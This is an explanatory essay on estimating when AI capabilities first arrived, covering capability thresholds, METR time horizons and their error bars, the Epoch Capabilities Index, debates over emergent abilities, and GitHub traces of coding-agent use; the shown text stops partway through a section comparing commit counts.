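# Estimating when AI capabilities first arrived from multiple independent indicators

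## What does it mean to say that an AI capability arrived on a date?

An AI capability is something an AI system can do, such as pass a biology exam or fix a bug in a program. Dating a capability means estimating when an AI system could first do it. Such estimates are common and usually give a month or year, but they often differ for what sounds like the same capability.

Estimates of when an AI capability arrived can differ partly because they rely on different evidence. An *indicator* is a kind of evidence that bears on the date, and there are four main kinds. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, gives the date when a system first reached a stated score. Records of use give the date when people began to leave *deployment traces*, the marks of real work with an AI system, such as a line in a code repository that names an AI as co-author. Papers and company announcements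 give the date when someone wrote up a result. Expert reports give the date when someone who knows the work well saw a system do it, or remembers seeing it.

Forecasters need such dates to score their predictions. On 14 January 2026, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, made forecasts for that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by the same researcher, reports that the forecasts about software engineering already looked much too conservative a month later. The researcher could check them only because the measurements were dated. Regulators need the dates because a rule about systems that can do some dangerous thing has to start applying on a particular day. Historians need them to get causes and effects in the right order. If hiring in a trade fell before AI could do the work, the explanation must be something else, or at least a less direct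 effect of AI.

### The threshold comes first

We can date a capability's arrival only after defining what counts as having it. A *capability threshold* is the level of performance, on specified tasks under specified conditions, that counts as having the capability. The *arrival date* is the date an AI system first met that threshold, whether or not anyone noticed.

People often skip this step. In an August 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that forecasters commonly make the mistake of using the same words to predict very different things. His essay *Broad timelines* (2026) has good examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gives 2030 as his median year, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 2032. Kokotajlo means AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Patel means AI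 that learns a white-collar job as easily as a person does, so readers can infer very little from the two-year gap about how far they disagree.

The choice of task alone can determine whether a capability counts as having arrived. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model as human-level on various professional and academic benchmarks but less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios, in a passage Willison (2023) quoted the same day. Both descriptions can be true, so whether "human-level AI" had arrived by then depends on whether the threshold is defined by exams or by jobs.

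The choice of success rate matters about as much. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators time skilled people on a set of software tasks, run each model on the same tasks, fit a curve of the model's success against the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of about an hour. Its 80% horizon is only ten minutes, and the first model in the series to exceed an hour at 80% was Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. So even by one evaluator's measurements, AI became able to do one-hour software tasks in either February 2025 or February 2026, depending on the success rate required.

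A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first series of estimates. On tasks that take a person between ninety minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who tried it only on the first group would have concluded that it could do two-hour tasks.

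The arrival date can also depend on which tasks are in the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how estimates changed when the evaluators revised their task set and enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose only from 56 minutes to 60, but GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because of the changed tasks and chance variation between runs. GPT-5 would have met a three-hour threshold only on the new set.

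The threshold also has to state how much help the system gets. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing time and further training used to draw out what a model can do, and a *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. When METR revised its tasks, it also moved its tests to a new software platform and ran the old tasks on both platforms. OpenAI's GPT-4o model had a horizon of 9.2 minutes on the old platform and 6.0 minutes on the new one, which METR took as fair evidence that the old harness got slightly more out of the model. The threshold has to limit cost as well, because otherwise it would count a system that gets the answer on its thousandth expensive try. METR, for example, limits the time and the amount of text that a model may use on each task.

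Finally, the arrival date depends on which humans the AI is compared with. METR times professionals who have about five years' experience on average but, like a new hire or a freelancer, start each task without prior context. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so matching METR's humans on a two-hour task is easier than matching the person who normally does that work.

### Six events that people call arrival

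Even people who agree on a threshold can mean different events by "arrived". In the order in which they usually happen, these are:

1. A trained model could meet the threshold, if someone elicited it properly.
2. Someone inside the laboratory sees it do so.
3. The developer shows it in public.
4. The developer releases it.
5. It works reliably in ordinary use.
6. Many people use it.

The arrival date, as defined above, is when a model could first meet the threshold, whether or not anyone had observed it doing so. Most published dates are instead those of the public demonstration or the release, because those events get news coverage.

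The events for GPT-4 were spread over more than six months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and the safety work on it, says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so the model had whatever abilities it gained from that training by then. OpenAI spent much of the time before release on further training to make the model safer and more helpful, and was still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023. It released GPT-4 on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*).

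Even inside OpenAI, GPT-4 could have an ability that its testers did not see. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, and more than fifty took part. They found the base model, which had been trained only on text, hard to use effectively, so OpenAI based its analysis on versions trained further to follow instructions. An expert who saw only the base model might well have dated some of GPT-4's abilities too late.

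Bill Gates, an outsider, left a more exact account. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a test for American high-school students, without training on the questions. He expected this to take two or three years. Zee News' *‘The Age of AI Has Begun’* quotes his recollection of a meeting in September at which the model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. An outside expert judged its written answers, according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates calls recent AI breakthroughs the biggest tech advance*. Gates called the model only "GPT", but the timing fits GPT-4.

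Members of the public used GPT-4 for more than a month before OpenAI announced that it existed. Microsoft had put an early version into the preview of its new Bing search engine about five weeks before the release, or around 7 February, without saying so. It confirmed this on the day of the release, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing’s AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI’s new GPT-4*. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) puts the confirmation on the Wednesday, but GeekWire was writing on the day itself and is probably right.

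There is no date for reliable ordinary use. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version of GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than the company's previous model at avoiding confident false statements about the world, but that doesn't establish whether anyone could rely on it. Wide use is not much easier to date, because knowing who had access doesn't tell us how many people used the model. Morris reported that by 16 March almost anyone could get into the Bing preview, while OpenAI's own site offered GPT-4 only to developers and to subscribers who paid $20 a month.

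### Earliest and latest possible dates

Nobody directly observes the moment when a model becomes able to do something, so the practical approach is to find the earliest and latest dates at which it could have happened. A *sighting* is one dated, checkable instance of an AI system showing the capability. The date of the first sound sighting is the *latest possible date*, because the capability cannot have arrived after it. The *earliest possible date* is a date before which the capability cannot have existed. Historians call these limits the *terminus ante quem* and the *terminus post quem*, respectively. For example, if a grave contains coins from 1588 and 1595 and lies under a wall finished in 1650, the burial happened between 1595, the date of the newer coin, and 1650.

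New evidence can narrow the bracket from either end. If the threshold is a near-perfect score on the multiple-choice part of the biology exam, someone who knew only of GPT-4's release would have put the latest possible date at 14 March 2023. Later that month Gates published his recollection, and this new evidence alone moved the date back six months, to September 2022. The reliability of the sighting depends on the conditions in the threshold. Gates had required that the model not be trained on the questions, but outsiders have only his word and OpenAI's that the company complied.

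The earliest possible date is harder to establish, because it requires proof that no system anywhere had the capability before then. A failed test doesn't come close to proving that. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. This is decent evidence that autonomous replication arrived later, but it doesn't set an earliest possible date, since the test covered one company's model and OpenAI's document leaves custom fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) out of its scope. Gaps in a series of measurements prove even less, because the series may leave out capable systems. METR warns readers not to treat its own list as a complete record of the most capable models.

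The earliest possible date can be firm for a single system, since GPT-4, for example, could do nothing before OpenAI began to train it. For AI as a whole, the earliest date is mostly a judgement, which deserves more trust the harder people had tried and failed before then. In the biology case, Gates guessed that the challenge would take two or three years, which suggests that OpenAI had no such capability to show him when he set it, a few months before September 2022. The capability therefore probably arrived within those few months, though the latest date is fairly firm and the earliest is less certain.

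### Gradual progress and sharp changes

A more basic objection is that progress is gradual, so any date is a convention. Time horizons support this objection. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, along a fairly smooth curve, so the arrival date depends on the choice of threshold. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, a threshold *k* times as long moves the arrival date by *D* × log₂ *k* months. With *D* at seven, requiring four-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks makes the date fourteen months later, and the curve gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

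Ord compares a vague threshold to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers see the cloud from below and bring a rope because of it. As they climb, a faint haze appears and thickens, but they can never agree that they have just entered the cloud. Ord thinks vague thresholds work well from a distance and badly close up. He thinks we are now close up to artificial general intelligence, which some people say has already arrived and others say has not.

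A reader of the essay objected that Ord's own milestones, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, would turn out just as disputable once they came near. Ord conceded that they are vague but replied that precise definitions also have a problem. If the threshold is the ability to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, the date depends on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with AI. This seems a fair defence of using vague milestones to plan ahead, but the objector has the better case when the goal is to date a past arrival, because that requires observing the capability, and nobody can do so without a way to check for it.

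The argument for sharp dates is based on usefulness. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and errors at each step are independent. If the chance of error per step is 5%, the whole job succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, the job succeeds 37% of the time, and if it is 0.1%, about 90%. Steady improvement at individual steps can therefore turn a system that almost always fails at the job into a dependable one fairly quickly.

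Handing work over also has a break-even point. If a job takes a person *T* minutes and checking the machine's attempt takes *C* minutes, handing it over saves time on average only when the success rate exceeds *C*/*T*. For a one-hour programming task with a fifteen-minute check, the model must succeed more than a quarter of the time. A sensible person would leave the tool alone until it passed that rate, then use it every day. People usually mean this sort of change when they say that coding agents "began to work" in a certain month.

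The change is real, but it is sharp only for one kind of user with one kind of task. A programmer who needs 45 minutes to check the same work has to wait until the AI succeeds three quarters of the time. Across a whole profession, these switches happen at different times, so the total looks gradual unless many break-even points lie close together. Where mistakes have serious consequences, the tolerable error rate may be 1% or less, but METR does not report horizons at 99% success. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

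Historians have had the same problem dating the end of the Middle Ages. The usual candidates are the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517. Their average, about 1480, is a useful label because it is within forty years of every candidate and gives students a rough date for the change. But nothing ended in 1480, and no newly found document could show that the true date was 1475. The average also drops to 1467 if Luther's theses are left out.

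The four events are a conquest, a printed book, a voyage and a religious quarrel, so their dates are not four measurements of one thing. Averaging them is like averaging the dates when GPT-4 finished training and was released, which gives a day around the end of November 2022, when nothing in particular happened to GPT-4. An average can mean more when every date in it is a rough estimate of when the same threshold was reached, because some of the errors may then cancel.

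## How do benchmarks give a date, and how precise is it?

The simplest way to date a capability from a benchmark is to choose a score, find the first model that reached it, and take that model's release date. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of three hours at 50% success on METR's revised set of software tasks. In the figures METR published in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 is above the threshold at 214 minutes, and its earlier model o3 is below it at 121. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, so it probably first had a model that could meet the threshold during those sixteen weeks.

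The later end of that interval is firm if the test result is right. The earlier end is only a reasonable guess, because OpenAI may already have had something better in-house when it released o3.

Adding other companies' models can make the interval look much narrower than it is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, and METR put it at 114 minutes on the older version of the tasks. Using the last failure and the first success from any company would give an interval of two days. But a weak result from Anthropic is almost no evidence of what OpenAI had built, so the sixteen weeks between OpenAI's own releases are a better guide.

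If OpenAI's best horizon grew at a steady exponential rate between the two releases, it crossed three hours around 4 July. This interpolation is a fair estimate of when the trend reached three hours, but OpenAI released no model with a three-hour horizon that day, and a single training run might have jumped straight from below the threshold to well above it.

Dating a capability by the day a score appeared gives too late a date, because testing takes time. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model, and often longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added it to its list eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. Evaluators can also help date a capability by testing an old model on a new benchmark, but only while the model is still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

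A bigger problem is that we don't know for sure which models passed. METR's 95% confidence interval is 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and 74 to 201 minutes for o3, and both ranges include the three-hour (180-minute) threshold. GPT-5 may have fallen short of the threshold, or o3 may have met it, and either would mean the sixteen-week interval is in the wrong place.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

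A single benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near the top on an easy one. Tracking progress over years therefore requires connecting many tests of different difficulty.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with data from the research group Epoch AI, where three of the five work. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, that each benchmark has a single level of difficulty, and that the gap between the two determines the score:

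score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix both with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to. They set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so the formula predicts a WinoGrande score of about 83%. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it predicts about 93%. More than two years of progress adds only about ten points, so WinoGrande is of little use for dating recent capabilities.

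The data cover 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if a third model shares a benchmark with each of them. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores. Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates a rescaled version, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI).

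The formula contains no dates, so the steady rise in its capability estimates is informative. The capability of the best available models grew by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Capability also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation between models (R² = 0.85). Ho and colleagues convert capability to a horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, between METR's two estimates for the model.

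The assumption of a single capability level is obviously false, as Ho and colleagues say. It causes the least error when the capability being dated is broad. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Using the general scale to date a programming capability would therefore probably give too late a date for Anthropic's models. Because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, agreement between them is weaker evidence than the number of benchmarks suggests.

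New benchmarks cause a different error. When few models do well on a test, most of its scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method overestimates its difficulty. The predicted date for models reaching 50% on such a test would tend to be too late.

### From an error in the score to an error in the date

Suppose capability rises at a steady rate *r*, and a measurement of it is wrong by an amount *e*. The trend then seems to cross any given threshold too early or too late by

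error in date = *e*/*r*

At 0.55 units of progress a year, an error of 0.1 units moves the date by about 2.2 months. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress. The scale is therefore precise enough to estimate roughly when the leading models reached a level, but often not to determine which of them reached it first.

The rate is also uncertain, and this matters more the further the threshold is from the measured models. A level 0.55 units above GPT-5 is one year away at the central rate, ten months away at the fastest rate in the confidence interval and nearly fifteen months away at the slowest. Past capabilities usually have measured models on both sides of the threshold, so this uncertainty matters much less when dating them than in forecasting.

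The rate has also changed. Ho and colleagues looked for the date that best splits the history into a slower and a faster period, and found April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 after, so an error of 0.1 units corresponds to 3.4 months in the first period and 1.7 in the second. This result is uncertain, because the same search wrongly detected an acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. But METR had separately noticed that time horizons seemed to grow faster from 2024.

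Progress may have accelerated again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If all the leading models were improving at twice 0.689 units a year, an error of 0.1 units would shift a date by less than a month. Faster progress makes dates more precise, as long as the measurements don't get worse.

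Benchmarks give the most precise dates when models score about 50%, and less precise dates near the top of the scale. On a test of 250 questions, chance alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points when the score is near 50%. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, three points there correspond to about 2.6 months of progress. At 93%, where the curve is nearly flat, a true score three points lower would mean about nine months less progress, and one three points higher would mean about fourteen months more.

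### The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

METR's time horizon uses the same kind of curve, with the length of the task in place of the difficulty of the benchmark. The probability that a model completes a task is

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of about an hour at 50% and ten minutes at 80%, β is about 0.77, and the curve predicts that the model will complete a six-hour task 20% of the time. METR fits only *h* and β for each model, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement that could confirm the 50% one.

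These estimates can have wide errors. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample from its own tasks and the model's attempts at them, and fitting the curve again each time. The interval therefore mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set.

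The rule that turns a longer threshold into a later date also works for errors. With a doubling time of *D* months,

error in date = *D* × log₂(true horizon/estimated horizon)

Assume *D* is four months, which is roughly the recent pace. If the true horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes, the trend would reach 4 hours 49 minutes about 5.6 months after Opus 4.5 came out. If the true horizon was 20 hours 25 minutes, the trend passed 4 hours 49 minutes about 8.3 months before the release. Based on this measurement alone, the date could be anywhere from mid-March 2025 to mid-May 2026.

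One of the main developers of the time-horizon method wrote a note on its limits for METR (2026) in January and insisted that readers take these error bars literally. The developer had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even that narrower range corresponds to a difference of three and a half months in the estimated date.

The January revision of the tasks moved the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729 minutes. (METR's comparison gives the old interval as 110 to 1,268 minutes, slightly wider than the one it first published, probably because of variation in the random sampling.) With a four-month doubling time, the errors shrink to 3.7 months in one direction and 4.8 in the other. Most of the improvement came from longer tasks. The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

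The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones. The trend line became steeper because the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR retested fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. For a threshold two doublings beyond the last measured model, the shorter doubling time makes the expected date more than two months earlier.

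The January figures also changed. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported a mistake in how it had fitted the curves. A term meant to keep the fit from going to extremes had made every curve a little too shallow. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Other models can narrow the date a good deal. One cautious method is to find the last model whose whole interval is below the threshold and the first whose whole interval is above it. For a threshold of 4 hours 49 minutes on the revised tasks, the last model below is Claude Opus 4, whose interval ends at 170 minutes. The first above is Claude Opus 4.6, but only just. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic released the two models on 22 May 2025 and 5 February 2026, so the bracket is eight and a half months wide. The true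 uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because comparisons between models are more reliable than any one model's horizon. METR gives all the models the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together.

### What moves a benchmark date

METR's confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the set and how each attempt went, but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons changed much more. The table combines those results with those in METR's March note and converts each to months, again using a four-month doubling time.

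| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the curve-fitting mistake | up to 20% shorter | up to 1.3 months later |
| Use another reasonable curve | up to 35% shorter | up to 2.5 months later |
| Leave out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% shorter | 2.9 months later |
| Allow for random error in human times (Claude Opus 4.6) | 25–40% shorter | 1.7–2.9 months later |
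| Count failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | 1.4–2.2 months earlier |
| Allow for a systematic error in human times | up to 2.3 times longer or shorter | up to 4.8 months either way |

These shifts overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. When METR both left out the public tasks and allowed for random error in the human times, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes, a shift of 4.7 months. The lower figure is still inside the published interval, but close to the bottom.

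If a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training, which is a particular risk with public tasks, it can pass without having the capability, and the benchmark date will be too early. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's result drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few tasks in which the model has to optimise a piece of machine-learning code. METR attributes the drop to the large effect that a handful of tasks can have on the result, and this seems more likely than a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is good at similar tasks elsewhere.

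A company could also inflate its score without seeing the questions. The topics of METR's tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could train on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, which would lengthen its measured horizon. The post also criticizes the 2025 discussion of AI for resting on just 14 prompts. Whether training on similar problems counts as cheating depends on the capability threshold being dated. A model that has practised one kind of programming is better at that kind, but its score then gives too early a date for programming in general.

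Human baselines are imprecise, and not all of them are measured. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. One person's time is within a factor of three of the task's typical time in about 80% of cases. When nobody has a usable time, a researcher estimates one, and those estimates are within a factor of four about as often. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The times for the longest tasks are also the most likely to be overestimates, because a task can end up in that group when its time is guessed too high. This makes the best models look better than they are.

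METR averages task times using the geometric mean, and the ordinary mean would make them about 25% longer. If the threshold is matching humans, a comparison with slow or careless humans makes the date too early, as critics found with announcements of human parity in translation. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then be harder than their times suggest, which could bias the pace as well as the level, but only METR has the data to check.

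A poor harness makes the estimated date too late. When METR compared its old and new software platforms, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other, a difference that shifts the date by about a month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the platform where o3 did worse, with 164 minutes against 122, though that difference could be chance. These differences between two competent harnesses are small, and the gap can be far wider elsewhere, as on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

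When a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models can do nearly everything in it, the main effect is to make the upper limit of an ability estimate less certain. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. No task in the revised set takes longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there were very few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability, and the upper end of its interval reached 66 hours.

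In that situation, easy tasks can have a surprising effect on the estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, and fitting those failures makes METR's curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under fifteen minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This hypothetical model would have seemed about a month and a half further behind than the real one, despite being strictly better.

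Researchers also disagree about what an 80% horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and METR's curve describes a typical one. METR's own work on random error in the human times suggests instead that the horizons are perhaps 20% too short. The two estimates partly answer different questions. Someone who picks a one-hour task at random may get an unusually hard one, so a model needs to be much better to succeed 80% of the time on random tasks than on a typical task. A factor of ten shifts the date by about thirteen months, far more than any of the technical corrections in the table.

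The kind of task can matter even more. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both horizons double every four months, the screen tasks are about two years behind. A date from METR's main series therefore applies to self-contained software and research tasks with an automatic check, and the claim that "AI could do two-hour tasks" is incomplete unless it names the kind of task.

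### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 the best models METR had tested had reached time horizons of 16 hours, and METR warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable. It released harder tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some of the new tasks take people far longer than the old ones, others are more open-ended, and models are still improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answers. If horizons double every four months, a twofold error in the measured horizon moves the estimated date by four months,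 compared with seven months at the pace of 2019 to early 2025.

The update's title also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Companies can train models directly on tasks that a computer can check, and progress on those tasks has been fast, but it is much less clear how far that progress extends to work that needs judgement. Newsroom America describes two tests of this. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

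METR's verdict on the evaluation designs improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Grades like these can't be fitted with a curve, so the date is again an interval between a failure and a success. Here the interval is about a year wide, and the success is only borderline. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

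Benchmark dates are therefore more precise for some capabilities than for others. For software tasks that can be checked automatically, the trend can often date when AI crossed a threshold to within a few months, if everyone accepts METR's tasks and human completion times. Nobody has a comparable series for the ability to judge which research idea to pursue, and software time horizons don't measure that ability.

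### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All these conversions assume that ability rises fairly smoothly between releases. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues gave reasons to doubt this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

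Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five symbols and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If its chance of getting each symbol right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were doing better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence came from two all-or-nothing ways of scoring.

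Wei answered that for many tasks people care about the all-or-nothing score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of no use. This is consistent with the arithmetic in Schaeffer's reply, because smooth improvement in each symbol can produce a fast rise in correct answers. Either measure may be suitable, depending on the purpose.

When scores rise steeply, which corresponds to a large α in the formula used by Ho and colleagues, a few points of error in the score change the date very little. Partial credit is more useful before the threshold, because it can show that a model with a score of zero is getting close. But if the threshold is defined by correct answers, the date has to be based on correct answers too, and a smooth partial-credit curve can't move it earlier.

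Despite the dispute, new abilities are still unpredictable in practice. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, still lists the unpredictable emergence of capabilities as one of the technical difficulties in managing AI risks. An overall index may rise smoothly while a particular skill stays useless for years and then becomes useful within one or two releases, so a date for that skill has to come from tests of the skill itself.

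## What can records of real use show about when a capability arrived?

When an AI capability becomes useful, people start to use it, and some of that use leaves dated records. Programming leaves more of these than most work. Programmers keep a project's files in a shared repository and save each change as a commit, which includes a date, an author and a short message. Millions of repositories on GitHub are public, so researchers can search years of past work for the first signs of AI use.

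They look mainly for coding agents, AI systems that read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again until the task seems finished. Their use leaves four main kinds of deployment trace. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, by default ends its commit messages with a line that names Claude as co-author. Other agents, such as Devin, commit from a bot account. Many programmers keep a configuration file in the repository with instructions for the agent, often under a fixed name such as CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's Codex usually works on a separate branch whose name begins with "codex/", then submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change for someone to accept or reject.

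Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, collected these marks by reading the agents' documentation, inspecting repositories and running trial searches. The team now has 196 search rules for 63 agents. It left out some plausible rules, such as searching for CONVENTIONS.md, a guidance file recommended by the early agent Aider, because many projects use that name for rules meant for people. When the team checked about 400 commits that its rules had flagged, only eight were clearly wrong. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because the sample came from projects that had agent files as well as flagged commits, where a false match is less likely.

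### The share of projects that use agents

The same paper put the share of GitHub projects with agent traces at 15–19% in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) gives 22.20–28.66% of 128,018 projects. Both papers first appeared in January 2026, and both estimates come from the same study. The first paper took its figure from an early run, while the higher range comes from a revised version of the second paper, with data from 21 February 2026. A run at the end of October gave 15.85–22.60%. From that run to the February data, the lower end of the range rose by more than six points in under four months, while the number of projects hardly changed.

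The share of projects with agent files rose from 7.89% to 12.08%, and among the remaining projects, the share with flagged commits rose from 8.64% to 11.51%. Most of the rise is probably real, but some of it may come from better detection, because the list of search rules kept growing.

Each range arises because the lower figure counts only projects with a visible trace of agent use, while the upper one adds a guess about hidden use. Of the projects with agent files, 61.03% also have flagged commits. Robbes and colleagues assume that the same percentage holds for projects that use agents but have no such files, so the 12,951 of these they can detect would imply about 21,220 in all. They call this a very rough approximation. Neither figure describes all of GitHub, since the study includes only projects with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and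 recent activity.

The first trace in each project is more useful for dating than the total number of traces. The curve of first traces became steeper at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several companies released agents. It flattened somewhat from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. The first two bends coincide with product launches, so they could reflect either new abilities or easier access to existing ones. The 2026 rise is better evidence of new ability because the main products were already on sale, and Robbes and colleagues link it to stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.5. However, a similar rise might occur if people had time to try new tools over a holiday.

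### Two counts of Claude's commits

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the October 2025 copy of World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) gathered 7,786,771 commits with Claude as co-author, more than nine times as many, from public GitHub data for January 2025 to January 2026.

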